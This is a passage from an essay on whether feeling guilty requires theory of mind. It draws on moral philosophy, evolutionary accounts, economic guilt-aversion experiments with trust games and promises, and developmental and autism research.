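These are serious accounts of wrongness, but they make it harder to say whose mind a guilty person has to represent. Suppose a castaway believes everyone else on Earth is dead. He promised a dying companion a burial at the top of the hill. The day is hot, so he leaves the body on the beach, and later he feels guilty. No one is left to be angry with him. Gibbard can say that anger would make sense if there were anyone to feel it. Darwall can say that the castaway still belongs to a moral community and can hold himself to account on its behalf. Tomasello can say that he brought his group's perspective with him to the island.

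All three replies explain the castaway's guilt by appeal to absent people, whom he may be imagining. *A New Conceptualization of the Conscience* (Schalkwijk, 2018), a psychoanalytic account, holds that people evaluate themselves both in dealings with real others and in relation to others they have internalised. But an internalised parent could be a working model of a mind, which the castaway can consult about situations his parents never faced, or little more than a rule he remembers in his mother's voice. One test is to suppose he became convinced that his companion had not cared where he lay and that nobody at home would have blamed him. If his guilt vanished, it depended on his model of their minds, but if he still felt bad because he had given his word, it did not.

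Gibbard's theory is also an awkward fit for the argument. He explains wrongness partly in terms of guilt, so his explanation would be circular if guilt consisted of judging that one had done wrong. He therefore has to allow that people can feel guilty without first making that judgement, whereas the argument assumes that a guilty person must already have grasped a wrong.

### Three meanings of "requires"

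The claim that guilt requires theory of mind can mean that a person needs theory of mind to become capable of guilt, to have the concept of guilt, or to feel guilty each time. The numbered argument is for the third claim, but much of its support is only for the first two, which are weaker.

The claim that becoming capable of guilt requires a model of other minds is plausible because people learn what counts as wrong from others. Tomasello's account supports it, since he thinks children come to judge themselves by first sharing goals and standpoints with others. If the earliest wrongs a child understands are wrongs to someone, such as hitting a sister, then all three premises could be true of how guilt develops, even if adults can later feel guilty about mistreating a flag or breaking a vow. Panasiti and colleagues modelled the feedback in their card game on this kind of learning, in which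 a parent responds to bad behaviour with either reproach or sorrow for the victim. But a child could learn a good deal from a parent's face and tone without working out what the parent believes. Research on children and on people with autism can help establish whether guilt develops alongside theory of mind.

Anyone who has the concept of guilt can think of someone, themselves included, as feeling guilty, and so can think about mental states. This is true but not very interesting, because a creature might feel guilty without having the concept, just as a baby can be frightened without the concept of fear. Gibbard and Darwall support the more substantial claim that the idea of a moral wrong already includes the idea of other people's justified anger or blame.

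Even that version would not imply that guilty people are always thinking about someone's mind. A banknote has value only because other people will accept it, but a shopper can count her change without considering what anyone believes. Similarly, a person can apply the idea of a wrong without thinking through everything that explains it. *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 1993) explains that, for Gibbard, accepting a norm involves being ready to avow it in open discussion and to let it govern what one does. The castaway can keep that readiness even with nobody to talk to.

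Even if obligation depends on social relationships, it does not follow that someone who feels guilty must have those relationships in mind. According to Moral Apologetics' *Robert Adams, Finite and Infinite Goods*, the philosopher Robert Adams thinks that obligation depends on a system of social relationships. He uses "guilt" for an objective moral condition, which others may recognise even when the guilty person does not.

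To show that guilt requires theory of mind on every occasion, the argument needs each premise to hold whenever anyone feels guilty. The private vow and the flag are evidence that guilt is not always about having wronged another person. The comatose grandmother and the dead tomatoes are evidence that a person can grasp a harm without representing a mind. The argument therefore supports only a narrower claim, that guilt requires theory of mind on the occasion itself when it depends on what the other person thinks, feels or would resent. Only this kind of guilt requires someone who has already learned right from wrong to keep modelling other minds.

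### Empathy and the evolution of guilt

A related evolutionary question is whether members of a species had to understand each other's feelings before guilt could spread among them. Ramsey and Deem argue in *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt* that empathy had to come first, but they mean mainly the empathy of the people around the wrongdoer.

Earlier theories focus on how the prospect of guilt deters people from cheating and leave open why anyone would forgive a person who confessed. Ramsey and Deem propose that the people around the wrongdoer were already empathic. Empathy probably evolved before guilt, since many animals show simple forms of it, whereas guilt appears more complex and may be uniquely human. Onlookers who saw a wrongdoer suffering from guilt would have felt some of that distress themselves and wanted to end it. Empathy also tends to reduce anger, so they would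 have been readier to forgive the wrongdoer and cooperate again. Guilt would then have benefited the individual who felt it, with no need for competition between groups. Ramsey and Deem add that empathy could limit how much people demand before they forgive, a limit that was assumed in mathematical models of apology but not explained psychologically.

Ramsey and Deem use a deliberately minimal definition of empathy, in which an empathic person feels something of the pleasantness or unpleasantness of another's state and acts to prolong or relieve it. They leave open whether that person must also be aware of how the other feels, or even distinguish the other's distress from their own. An onlooker could therefore fill the role they describe without much theory of mind, and their account doesn't require the wrongdoer to have any.

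This account has a gap, however. Ramsey and Deem accept that guilt has no distinctive facial expression, and they suggest that people recognise it from costly conduct such as confessing and making amends. Onlookers can catch distress from a weeping face, but to recognise the feeling behind an offer to replace some tomatoes, they have to make an inference about a mind. So the more the account relies on conduct to keep out fakers, the more theory of mind the onlookers need.

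In *An evolutionary account of guilt*, the philosopher Charlie Kurth replies that Ramsey and Deem may have explained the wrong emotion. Their description of guilt as focused on acts, tied to responsibility and motivating repair rests on research that used one questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect. Critics say the questionnaire builds in this result, because its guilt items describe constructive reactions such as making amends, while its shame items describe avoidance and harsh self-criticism. Studies with other methods find much less difference between the two emotions, and some find that shame is more constructive. The courtroom evidence is also ambiguous, because the transcripts in some of the mock trials gave the remorseful defendant downcast eyes and a trembling voice, which sounds more like shame.

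Kurth then argues that shame fits the evolutionary story at least as well. It plausibly developed from the submissive displays that subordinate animals use to avoid attack, and it probably appeared after empathy but before guilt. Empathic onlookers would have been just as ready to take back someone visibly ashamed. If shame was already restoring wrongdoers to the group, it is unclear why selection would have produced a second painful and complicated emotion to do nearly the same job. One could answer that evolution often adds back-up signals, but Kurth replies that guilt could serve as a back-up without being a biological adaptation.

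Kurth thinks guilt is more likely a product of culture. As people moved from small communities into large societies, gossip and public scolding became less effective at controlling their behavior, and guilt may have spread as a learned way of acknowledging harm and making amends. People already tended to accept amends from those who were ashamed, so they would have accepted them from the guilty too. As evidence, Kurth cites guilt's lack of a distinctive facial expression, the absence of clear precursors in other primates, and reports that some small-scale societies have no word for guilt. The last point is weak, since people can have an emotion they have not named. But his case against Ramsey and Deem does not depend on it, because the overlap between guilt and shame is enough to show that their account does not explain guilt in particular.

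If Kurth's sequence is right, the first people to feel guilt could probably already read minds, because he thinks shame builds on mind-reading that is more sophisticated than empathy. They didn't necessarily use that ability every time they felt guilty. Kurth also says Ramsey and Deem's argument might work with contagious distress, which is simpler than empathy and spreads between individuals the way crying spreads among babies.

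Catching someone's distress is much simpler than forming a belief about their beliefs. Schalkwijk cites a proposal that people have two systems for understanding one another, a fast one for emotions and a slower one, associated with theory of mind, for beliefs. Nora could use the first without the second. If she sees Ben's face fall when he opens the gate, she may feel some of his misery. That alone is not guilt, since she would feel the same if a hailstorm had flattened his garden. It could become guilt once she connects his misery with her failure to water the garden, and she can make that connection without considering what he had expected to find.

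But while Ben is still on the train, his misplaced trust keeps him cheerful. If all Nora could do was share his feelings, she would feel cheerful too.

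## Guilt as letting down another person's expectations

Nora can't foresee how Ben will feel when he opens the gate unless she knows what he expects to find. Economists have built a theory called guilt aversion around such expectations, in which people dislike giving others less than they believe those others expected. The theory defines guilt in terms of beliefs about other minds, so it cannot settle whether guilt requires such beliefs. But economists have tested its predictions against those of simpler theories, in which people follow a rule or compare payoffs.

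### Simple guilt

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, gave the theory its general form. In their terms, Nora lets Ben down if her choice leaves him with less than he expected before the game began. With two players, someone with what they call simple guilt tries to maximise

utility = own payoff − θ × shortfall

The shortfall is what the other player expected minus what he got, or zero if he got at least what he expected. The guilt sensitivity θ (theta) is how many units of her own payoff a player would give up to avoid letting the other down by one unit. Only the part of the shortfall she could have prevented counts. If hail would have flattened Ben's tomatoes anyway, Nora has nothing to feel guilty about, however much he was looking forward to them.

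Suppose again that watering takes 1 unit from Nora and gives Ben 2. If Ben thought it 90 per cent likely that she would water, he expected 1.8 units from her. Staying in saves her 1 unit but brings guilt worth 1.8θ, so she waters if θ is above about 0.56. If he thought it only 25 per cent likely, he expected 0.5 units, and she waters only if θ is above 2. If he has forgotten the agreement and expects nothing, she stays in however high θ is. The theory describes the second Nora's guilt but not that of the first, who would feel just as bad if Ben had forgotten.

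The shortfall depends on what Ben expected, which Nora cannot observe. She has to act on an estimate, which is a second-order belief. If Ben is counting on her but she thinks he has forgotten, she will stay in without feeling guilty. For this reason, Battigalli and Dufwenberg assume only that a player tries to maximize the formula's expected value, given her beliefs, and do not present it as a description of what she feels. Their model leaves out the effort of forming nested beliefs. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper, applies the same formula to software agents that learn by trial and error.

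### Guilt from blame

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe guilt from blame, in which a player cares how far the other thinks she meant to let him down. This requires more levels of belief. Nora's estimate of what Ben expected determines how badly she thought she would let him down. Ben's guess about her estimate is a third-order belief. To foresee his blame while she is still deciding, Nora needs a fourth-order belief, that Ben believes that she believes that he expected her to water.

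In one of their examples, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide, without consulting the other, whether to steal it. A lone thief gets $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Suppose both have a guilt sensitivity of 1.5 and everyone expects both to abstain. With simple guilt, stealing alone brings $2 and guilt worth $3, so neither steals. With guilt from blame, what matters is whom Cleo suspects, and she sees only that her money is gone. She thinks one thief is far more likely than two, so the probability she gives to Ann having stolen and the probability she gives to Bob having stolen cannot both be above one half. At least one of them therefore faces blame worth at most $1.50 and does better by stealing.

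People feel guilty about offences that nobody has noticed. This fits simple guilt better than guilt from blame, which is closer to a fear of reproach.

Neither version requires the player to have done anything wrong. A burglar who expects an unlocked door is let down if the owner locks it, so a sufficiently guilt-averse owner would leave it unlocked. Conversely, workers whose employer always pays late stop expecting their wages on time, so a guilt-averse employer should feel less guilty the longer this goes on, which seems backwards. A defender could reply that norms usually shape expectations. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) gives the example of tipping: American waiters expect about 15 per cent because that is the norm, and customers pay it because they would feel guilty about disappointing them. This reply works as long as people expect others to follow the norm,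 but the workers no longer expect their employer to.

### A trust game with a die

Charness and Dufwenberg tested the theory with a two-player game. Player A first chooses whether to enter a partnership with player B (In) or not (Out). If A enters, B chooses whether to roll a die, which costs B $4 and will probably benefit A.

| Choices | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Out | $5 | $5 |
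| A chooses In, B chooses Don't Roll | $0 | $14 |
| A chooses In, B chooses Roll | $12 with probability 5/6, otherwise $0 | $10 |

Because of the die, a player A who ends up with nothing cannot tell whether B refused to roll or rolled a one. If B cares only about money, B does not roll, and if A expects this, A stays out. Each then gets $5, although rolling would have given B $10 and A an average of $10.

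Let τ (tau) be the probability of Roll that B thinks A has in mind. Since A gets $10 on average if B rolls, B believes that A expects 10τ dollars. Not rolling leaves A with nothing, so it causes a shortfall of 10τ. B therefore rolls if

14 − θ × 10τ < 10, or θ > 0.4/τ

If B thinks that A puts the chance of Roll at only 20 per cent, B rolls only if θ is above 2, which means caring about A's disappointment more than twice as much as about B's own money. If B thinks that A puts it at 80 per cent, a θ above 0.5 is enough. (Charness and Dufwenberg write γ for this sensitivity, which is not the guilt cost γ of the evolutionary models.)

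A promise can therefore make itself credible. Suppose B's θ is 1 and B thinks A puts the chance of Roll at 30 per cent. Not rolling would cause B $3 worth of guilt but save B $4, so B does not roll. If B promises to roll and now thinks A puts the chance at 70 per cent, the guilt rises to $7 and B keeps the promise.

### Rivals that need less information

People may instead dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Suppose B dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing a fixed sum k. B then keeps a promise to roll if k is above $4. B needs to remember only the promise to apply this rule.

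Another possibility is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. A player loses α for every dollar she is behind the other player and β for every dollar she is ahead. B is $14 ahead after Don't Roll. After Roll, B is $2 behind if the roll succeeds and $10 ahead if it fails. B therefore rolls if β is above about 0.32 + 0.14α. B needs to know only the payoffs, not what A expected.

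| Motive | What B has to know besides B's own payoff | B rolls if |
|---|---|---|
| Simple guilt | A's payoff and what A expected | θ > 0.4/τ |
| Fixed cost of breaking a promise | Whether B promised | k > 4 |
| Inequity aversion | A's payoff | β > 0.32 + 0.14α |

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) uses "guilt" in a different sense, as a label for one of Fehr and Schmidt's two parameters (the other is "envy"). Here it means a dislike of having more than others, which involves no beliefs about anyone's mind.

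Charness and Dufwenberg point out that inequity aversion alone cannot explain why talking beforehand would change what B does, because talking leaves the payoffs the same. It is harder to tell whether promises work by raising expectations or because people dislike breaking them.

### Promises and expectations

Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game with participants in Santa Barbara. Without messages, 20 of 45 B's chose Roll (44 per cent). When B could first write A a note, 28 of 42 chose Roll (67 per cent). Notes from A to B made no significant difference. In another version, where Out paid each player $7, notes from B raised the share of B's who chose Roll from 25 to 49 per cent. Promises accounted for much of the effect. Across both versions, 79 per cent of the B's who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who wrote something else or nothing.

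After the players had chosen, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the A's what proportion of B's would roll, and asked the B's to guess the average answer among A's who had chosen In. In the sessions without notes and with the original payoffs, B's who rolled guessed 54 per cent on average and those who did not guessed 40. With notes from B, the average guesses were 73 and 45. Guilt aversion, unlike a fixed aversion to lying, predicts this pattern.

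The link between promises and beliefs is weaker. On average, B's guessed 63 per cent if they had promised and 55 per cent if they had not. At those averages, the guilt sensitivity B needs in order to roll falls only from 0.73 without a promise to 0.63 with one. If guilt aversion alone explained the gap in roll rates between 33 and 79 per cent, nearly half the players would need a sensitivity in that narrow range. The averages are only a rough guide, and people who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise. Still, promises probably did more than raise expectations.

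The false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think and act as they do, could also explain the correlation between beliefs and rolling. A B who has decided to roll may suppose that most B's would roll and that the A's know it. The decision would then produce the belief. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

They had some evidence against a fixed cost of lying. Among B's with similar guesses about A's expectations, those who could send a note were no more likely to roll than those who could only receive one. This is a weak test, since only 24 of the 42 B's who could send a note made a promise. A later experiment in Charness and Dufwenberg's *Broken Promises* (2008) allowed only a bare promise or no message, and people behaved much as they did without any messages. If people simply disliked breaking promises, a bare promise should have changed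 their behavior too. But they may not have regarded sending a ready-made message as giving their word.

### Keeping one's own promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, varied promises and expectations separately. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena played eight rounds, with a new partner each time. The two students in each pair exchanged messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one of them to make B's choice, with the same payoffs as in Santa Barbara but in euros. Half of these deciders then got a new partner. They knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received from someone else. The partners did not know whether there had been a switch, so a partner who had received a promise would expect just as much either way.

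The table shows what deciders did after they themselves had promised to roll. The belief is their estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how strongly the partner expected them to roll.

| The decider's partner | Average second-order belief | Chose Roll |
|---|---|---|
| The person to whom they had made the promise | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new partner with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

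Deciders thought the partners in the first two rows expected about the same, but they were much more likely to roll for the person they had made the promise to. Between the last two rows, what they thought their partners expected fell clearly, but their behaviour hardly changed. If people were only trying to live up to expectations, deciders should have behaved about the same in the first two rows and differently in the last two.

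A promise seems to have mattered only towards the person who received it. When deciders had a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, 54 per cent rolled, whether or not they had themselves promised to roll. So they were also not following a general rule of doing whatever they had said they would do.

Vanberg also found that deciders with higher second-order beliefs were more likely to roll, even after he controlled for promises and switches. Either guilt aversion or the false consensus effect could explain this.

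### Telling people what the other expects

One way to exclude false consensus is to tell people what their partner expects before they choose. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues did this in three experiments in *Testing guilt aversion* (2010). They asked recipients to guess what they would get, without telling them that the other player would see the guess, so recipients had no reason to exaggerate in the hope of getting more. According to an earlier version of the paper, 455 students in Sweden and Norway took part.

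In the simplest experiment, 84 people each divided 120 Swedish kronor with a stranger. The recipients expected 32 per cent on average and got 24. The correlation between what a recipient expected and what the other person gave was −0.075. It was 0.085 in a trust game where the second player decided how much of a multiplied investment to return, and −0.071 in a repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's game without messages. None differs significantly from zero. In the repeat, the B's who rolled had seen an average guess of 42 per cent, and those who did not had seen 46.

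This is the strongest evidence against guilt aversion as a general motive, but the repeat of the trust game had only 44 pairs, and a correlation near zero could also result from people responding in opposite ways. Someone who wants to repay kindness might roll less when A expects more, because entering a partnership is less generous if A is confident of profiting from it. If other players are guilt-averse and roll more, the two responses could cancel out.

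Showing people the guess may also have changed their behaviour. In *A note on testing guilt aversion*, Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens compared this method with asking decision-makers what they thought the other person expected, and with letting them choose an action for each of several possible expectations. The latter two methods gave similar results. Showing people the other player's real guess made them significantly kinder when the guess was low, perhaps because they felt sorry for someone who expected so little. Extra kindness at low expectations would flatten the relationship between expectations and kindness that Ellingsen and colleagues were looking for.

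### Later experiments

Later experiments have found more support for guilt aversion, though not in every setting. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied people's beliefs about what the recipient of their promise expected, and found that these beliefs affected whether they kept the promise. They proposed that people care about another person's expectations when those expectations come from their own promise. This would also explain why Vanberg's deciders did little for partners who were relying on someone else's promise.

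Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt aversion and moral commitment*, extended Vanberg's design with 384 students in Rome. They told both players the chance of a switch, which was either 25 or 75 per cent. A partner who had received a promise could rely on it more when a switch was unlikely. To isolate the effect of expectations, they looked at deciders who had promised to roll but then got a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Men rolled 50 per cent of the time when the partner had reason to expect more and 27 per cent when the partner had reason to expect less. Women rolled 33 and 35 per cent of the time, respectively.

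The evidence for a difference between men and women is tentative. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and each of the high-expectation groups made fewer than 50 decisions. The change in the odds shifted men's second-order beliefs by 0.14 and women's by only 0.07, so the women may have had less to respond to. Half the sessions came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, so this was not a fully independent test.

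The effect of promises was more consistent. Women rolled more often for the person they had made a promise to than for a new partner who had been promised by someone else, by 52 to 33 per cent when expectations were high and by 56 to 35 per cent when they were low. Men showed a clear difference only when expectations were low, by 60 to 27 per cent. When expectations were high, they rolled about half the time for either partner. Either their own promise or a high expectation may have been reason enough for men to roll. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues also report that when Kleinknecht repeated Vanberg's experiment in 2019, she found evidence of guilt aversion where he had not.

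Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*, used a questionnaire to measure how the second player's choice depended on beliefs, and in some sessions disclosed the answers to both players. Guilt aversion was the most common motive. But such a questionnaire has to draw attention to the other player's expectations, and people may think less about those expectations when they aren't asked about them.

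In *Guilt and Fairness* (2024; journal version 2026), Stringhi changed the payoffs instead of the beliefs. In his control game, the second player could either share, which gave both players €8, or take €11 and leave the first player with nothing. In the other version, he doubled only the first player's payoffs, so sharing gave the first player €16 and the second still €8. For any given belief about how likely sharing was, not sharing now left the first player twice as far below the payoff they expected. Guilt-averse second players should therefore have shared more, while those who disliked earning less than the other player should have shared less.

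Among 128 participants, the rate of sharing fell from 44 per cent in the control game to 20 per cent in the other. Second players also thought the others expected less of them, with their average second-order belief falling from 0.35 to 0.20. Guilt aversion does not explain the drop in sharing even with these lower expectations. At those averages, the shortfall from not sharing was 0.35 × 8 = €2.80 in the control game and 0.20 × 16 = €3.20 in the other, so guilt should still have been slightly stronger in the second case.

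Stringhi concludes that concern about inequality was the main motive. But sharing fell because people disliked having less than others, which is closer to envy than to guilt. His results show that envy can outweigh guilt when sharing makes someone else much richer, but not that people ignore expectations when the payoffs are equal.

### Tracking beliefs or following rules

People seem to rely on more than one of these methods. The evidence that they keep their own promises even when expectations stay the same is fairly strong, since Vanberg found this effect and so did Di Bartolomeo and colleagues. The evidence that they respond to expectations alone is weaker and depends more on the studies' methods and participants.

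Vanberg's deciders treated a promise as something they owed to a particular partner. To keep such a promise, a person has to remember what she promised and to whom, but she does not need theory of mind on each occasion, because she does not have to estimate what the partner now expects.

These results don't show how often people feel guilty for either reason, because the researchers inferred motives mainly from choices and reported beliefs. As Vanberg points out, someone who keeps a promise for its own sake may also be trying to avoid guilt. The two theories differ over whether that guilt would come from giving the other person a worse outcome than they expected or from failing to do what one ought. Someone might also keep a promise because she thinks it right, without anticipating any guilt.

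## Evidence from children, autism, psychopathy and brain imaging

People who play trust games already have a theory of mind, so their choices cannot show whether anyone could feel guilty without one. Other psychologists study people whose theory of mind is still developing or works differently. If people must use theory of mind every time they feel guilty, nobody should feel guilty before acquiring it, and people who find it hard to work out what others think should feel less guilt than most. If people need it only to become capable of guilt, they may later feel guilty without using it, but they still should not feel guilty before acquiring it.

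Many of these studies test whether people can recognise guilt or embarrassment in someone else. This takes some theory of mind whatever the emotion, because it means working out what another person feels. Someone who does badly on these tests may still feel guilty as often as anyone else, so only studies of people's own guilt bear directly on whether feeling guilty requires a model of other minds.

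### Broken toys and fallen towers

According to the usual account in developmental psychology, children cannot feel guilt until they have a theory of mind. *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank* lists three prerequisites: a child must be aware of herself as separate from others, which usually happens at 18 to 24 months; she must know that there are rules for behaviour; and she must be able to attribute thoughts and feelings to other people, so that she realises they have expectations of her and judge her. *Shame and development of self* likewise holds that self-conscious emotions, which include guilt, require the ability to mentalize. Children usually pass explicit false-belief tests, such as the one with Sally's marble, at about four or five, the same age that *Embodied affectivity* gives for acquiring a theory of mind.

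Children act as if they feel guilty well before then. In the 1990s, researchers began to use a task in which a child plays with an experimenter's treasured toy, such as a teddy bear, that is rigged to break. When its arm falls off, the child believes that she broke the toy. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* (Nikolić and Hepach, 2026) reports that some two- to four-year-olds tried to repair the toy and accepted responsibility. Others looked away or avoided the experimenter, which researchers usually interpret as shame. More recent studies found both patterns at 18 months. Toddlers who tried to mend the toy or confessed were also quicker to help the experimenter with something unrelated afterwards.

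Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues ran some of the early studies using mishaps of this kind. Vaish (2018), in *The prosocial functions of early social emotions*, considers such studies suggestive but inconclusive. On her account, guilt combines sympathy for a victim with the awareness that one caused the harm, and either part alone could make a child reach for the broken arm. Children might feel sorry for the experimenter without realising that they were responsible, or want to undo what they did without feeling sorry for anyone.

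Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2016), in *The Early Emergence of Guilt-Motivated Prosocial Behavior*, varied both whether children seemed to have caused an accident and whether it harmed anyone. They tested 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds in a game where a marble knocked over part of a tower. According to The Atlantic, the experimenter asked the children not to damage the tower, turned her back, and said "Oh no" in a mildly sad voice when she saw the damage. The accident seemed to be the child's own fault in some cases and an adult helper's in others. In two further conditions, the same kind of mishap harmed nobody.

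The three-year-olds did most to put things right, in words and actions, when they had caused the accident and it had harmed someone. The two-year-olds did more whenever someone had been harmed, whoever was responsible. This is good evidence that by age three, children respond specifically to having harmed someone. Two-year-olds who try to mend a teddy bear may only feel sympathy.

Sympathy at this age doesn't depend on seeing someone upset. Emotion Researcher's *Social Emotions and their Prosocial Functions in Early Childhood* describes a study in which children who were under two or had just turned two showed more concern for an adult who had been harmed than for one who had not, even though the adult showed no distress. The children who showed more concern also helped more later. The children may have imagined how the victim felt or responded to the harm itself.

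A child might also mend a tower out of fear of a scolding. Vaish and colleagues' design makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A child who feared blame for any accident would have tried just as hard to repair the tower when the accident harmed nobody, but a shrewder child would expect trouble only when somebody was upset. Nikolić and Hepach raise the possibility of fear mainly for children who avoid the experimenter. They suggest comparing those children's behaviour with their reactions to something frightening that involves no wrongdoing, such as meeting a stranger. Primatologists have the same difficulty telling guilt from fear in submissive macaques, as do dog owners when a dog looks guilty.

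Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017), in *Children's Intrinsic Motivation to Provide Help Themselves After Accidentally Harming Others*, measured the pupils of 128 two- and three-year-olds, because pupils widen when a person is aroused and children are unlikely to control this. They took the measurements before and after an accident, while the children watched neutral video clips. The children thought they were starting a toy train by hitting a button, but an adult was operating it by remote control. The train then had an accident that harmed another player. Either the child or an adult seemed to have caused it, and either the child or another adult put things right.

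| Who seemed to cause the harm | Who repaired it | The child's arousal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The child | The child | Fell |
| The child | An adult | Stayed high |
| An adult | The child | Fell |
| An adult | Another adult | Fell |

Children who had only witnessed the accident were content for anyone to help, while those who thought they had caused it seemed to want to make the repair themselves. This pattern was clear in three-year-olds and weaker in two-year-olds. If the weaker result is reliable, two-year-olds may register their own responsibility before they know how to act on it. But wide pupils show only that a child is aroused. She might have felt guilty, or worried that the other player would go on blaming her. Hepach and colleagues say only that guilt is a possible explanation.

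### What a three-year-old understands

If three-year-olds feel guilty, they do so about a year before most children pass an explicit false-belief test. This comparison is reasonable evidence that guilt does not require explicitly understanding that someone else's belief can be false, although it relies on typical ages and some children pass early.

It is weaker evidence that guilt can occur with no theory of mind at all. Theory of mind also includes understanding what people want and feel, which children manage earlier. When the experimenter asked the children not to damage her tower, she both told them what she wanted and gave them a rule. A child who felt bad afterwards could have been thinking about what the experimenter had wanted or about having broken the rule. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could let a child break a rule about a tower after the child had learned that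 the owner no longer cared about the tower. That would resemble the case in which Ben has forgotten the agreement and Nora still feels bad.

Another reply is that young children already follow other people's thoughts but can't yet put this into words. Nikolić and Hepach describe recent theories that self-conscious emotions need only implicit abilities, which work automatically and outside awareness. They cite evidence that infants acquire implicit forms of mentalizing and perspective-taking very early, and think this may explain why such emotions appear so soon.

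The evidence for implicit belief-tracking is disputed. Much of it comes from studies of where infants look. Typically, infants look longer when someone reaches for an object in a place where she had no way of knowing it was, as though they expected her to act on her false belief. Several later teams failed to reproduce some of the best-known results, and infants may be responding to simpler features of the scene. Even if infants do track beliefs, it would take another experiment to show that toddlers use this ability when they break a teddy bear. And if any unconscious sensitivity to other people counts as theory of mind, it is hard to imagine what a child could do to show that she felt guilty without it.

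Children seem to recognise guilt in others later than they feel it. In *Young children's responses to guilt displays*, Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2011) concluded that four-year-olds know what an apology is for, but only five-year-olds grasp the remorse behind it. By Vaish's account, children watched videos of two wrongdoers. One said she had not meant to do it and that it was her fault, but did not say sorry. The other showed no remorse. Five-year-olds preferred the remorseful one and gave her more. Four-year-olds had no consistent preference unless the wrongdoer said "sorry". In another study, three-year-olds did not think better of a wrongdoer who apologised.

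Vaish suggests that part of this delay arises because the studies relied on interview questions that very young children find hard. Guilt may also be harder to spot because it has no single facial expression. If the order is real, it matters for the evolutionary models, because children seem able to feel guilty about their own conduct, as agents with non-social guilt do, about two years before they can reliably respond to someone else's guilt, as social guilt requires.

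Understanding a victim may still make guilt stronger. Colasante, Gao and Malti (2019) found in *Aware and tuned to care* that, among 150 eight-year-olds, those who were better at recognising distress and more sympathetic expected to feel more guilt after harming someone. The children were predicting their feelings, and a correlation does not show what caused what. Recognising distress also means reading a feeling, not a belief. Nikolić and Hepach describe an experiment with six- to ten-year-olds that gives firmer evidence of cause. Children who thought their misdeed had distressed another child were more likely to share stickers with that child and write a note than children who thought it had caused no distress.

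### Autism

On average, autistic people score lower than non-autistic people on tests of theory of mind, but their scores vary widely and many do well. *Embodied affectivity* notes that some also work out deliberately what others are feeling. This is theory of mind in its most explicit form. Because autistic people as a group don't lack theory of mind, comparing them with non-autistic people can show at most whether guilt tends to be weaker where some kinds of mind-reading are harder.

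Several of the best-known studies are about recognising emotions. In *Making Sense of Self-Conscious Emotion*, Heerey, Keltner and Capps (2003) showed photographs of faces to autistic and non-autistic children. The autistic children had more trouble identifying self-conscious emotions such as embarrassment and shame, but not other emotions. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for theory-of-mind scores. This clearly links theory of mind to recognising someone else's embarrassment, but it does not show that the autistic children felt less guilt, or even less embarrassment.

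Jankowski and Pfeifer (2021), in *Self-Conscious Emotion Processing in Autistic Adolescents*, used videos of teenagers acting embarrassed or proud. Autistic participants recognised these emotions and felt some of them in sympathy. When a video required more perspective-taking, their ratings followed the situation more closely than non-autistic participants' ratings did. For example, someone judging by the situation might say that a poor singer who looks delighted must be embarrassed. Jankowski and Pfeifer suggest that autistic adolescents may be applying learned social rules where others read minds more automatically.

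The researchers didn't study guilt or how people react to their own wrongdoing. But anyone, autistic or not, could come to feel guilty in a similar way, by applying a learned rule about promises to their own conduct.

Williams and Happé (2010), in *Recognising 'social' and 'non-social' emotions in self and others*, tested 21 autistic children and 21 non-autistic children with learning disabilities, matched for age and verbal ability. Both groups averaged about twelve years old. They asked the children to define nine emotions, including guilt, and to describe a time when they had felt each one. Then they showed the children silent five-second clips of actors and asked which emotion each actor was expressing.

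Both groups found guilt, pride and embarrassment harder than emotions such as fear and happiness, but did about equally well as each other. For their own experiences of the three social emotions, the 18 autistic children who completed this part scored 55 per cent and the other children 50. For recognising the emotions in the clips, the scores were 41 and 35 per cent. Neither difference was significant, nor was the difference on guilt alone. One autistic child had felt guilty for biting their mother the day before. A child in the other group had felt guilty for telling a friend that she could stay and then letting someone else stay instead.

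Children who were better at recognising social emotions in the clips also described their own more appropriately. The correlation was 0.70 among the autistic children and 0.47 in the comparison group, after controlling for age and verbal ability. Williams and Happé had expected no link among the autistic children, because they thought these children might be using separate learned strategies for the two tasks. After seeing the result they considered that less likely, though the children might have used a single strategy for both.

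The study has three limits. Before asking for each memory, the experimenter explained when people typically feel the emotion, so a child could have searched for an event that fitted the explanation. The researchers did not measure theory of mind, so they could not test whether the children who described guilt well were also good at reading minds. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

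Earlier results conflict. Williams and Happé report that Losh and Capps (2006) found that autistic children without intellectual disability gave accounts of guilt and other social emotions that were less coherent and less appropriate to the situation. In the same year, Hobson and his colleagues compared groups of only twelve and found no such difference for guilt or pride. But the autistic children's parents said they saw little sign of social emotions at home. Either the children knew more about guilt than they felt, or they felt it but didn't show it in ways their parents recognised.

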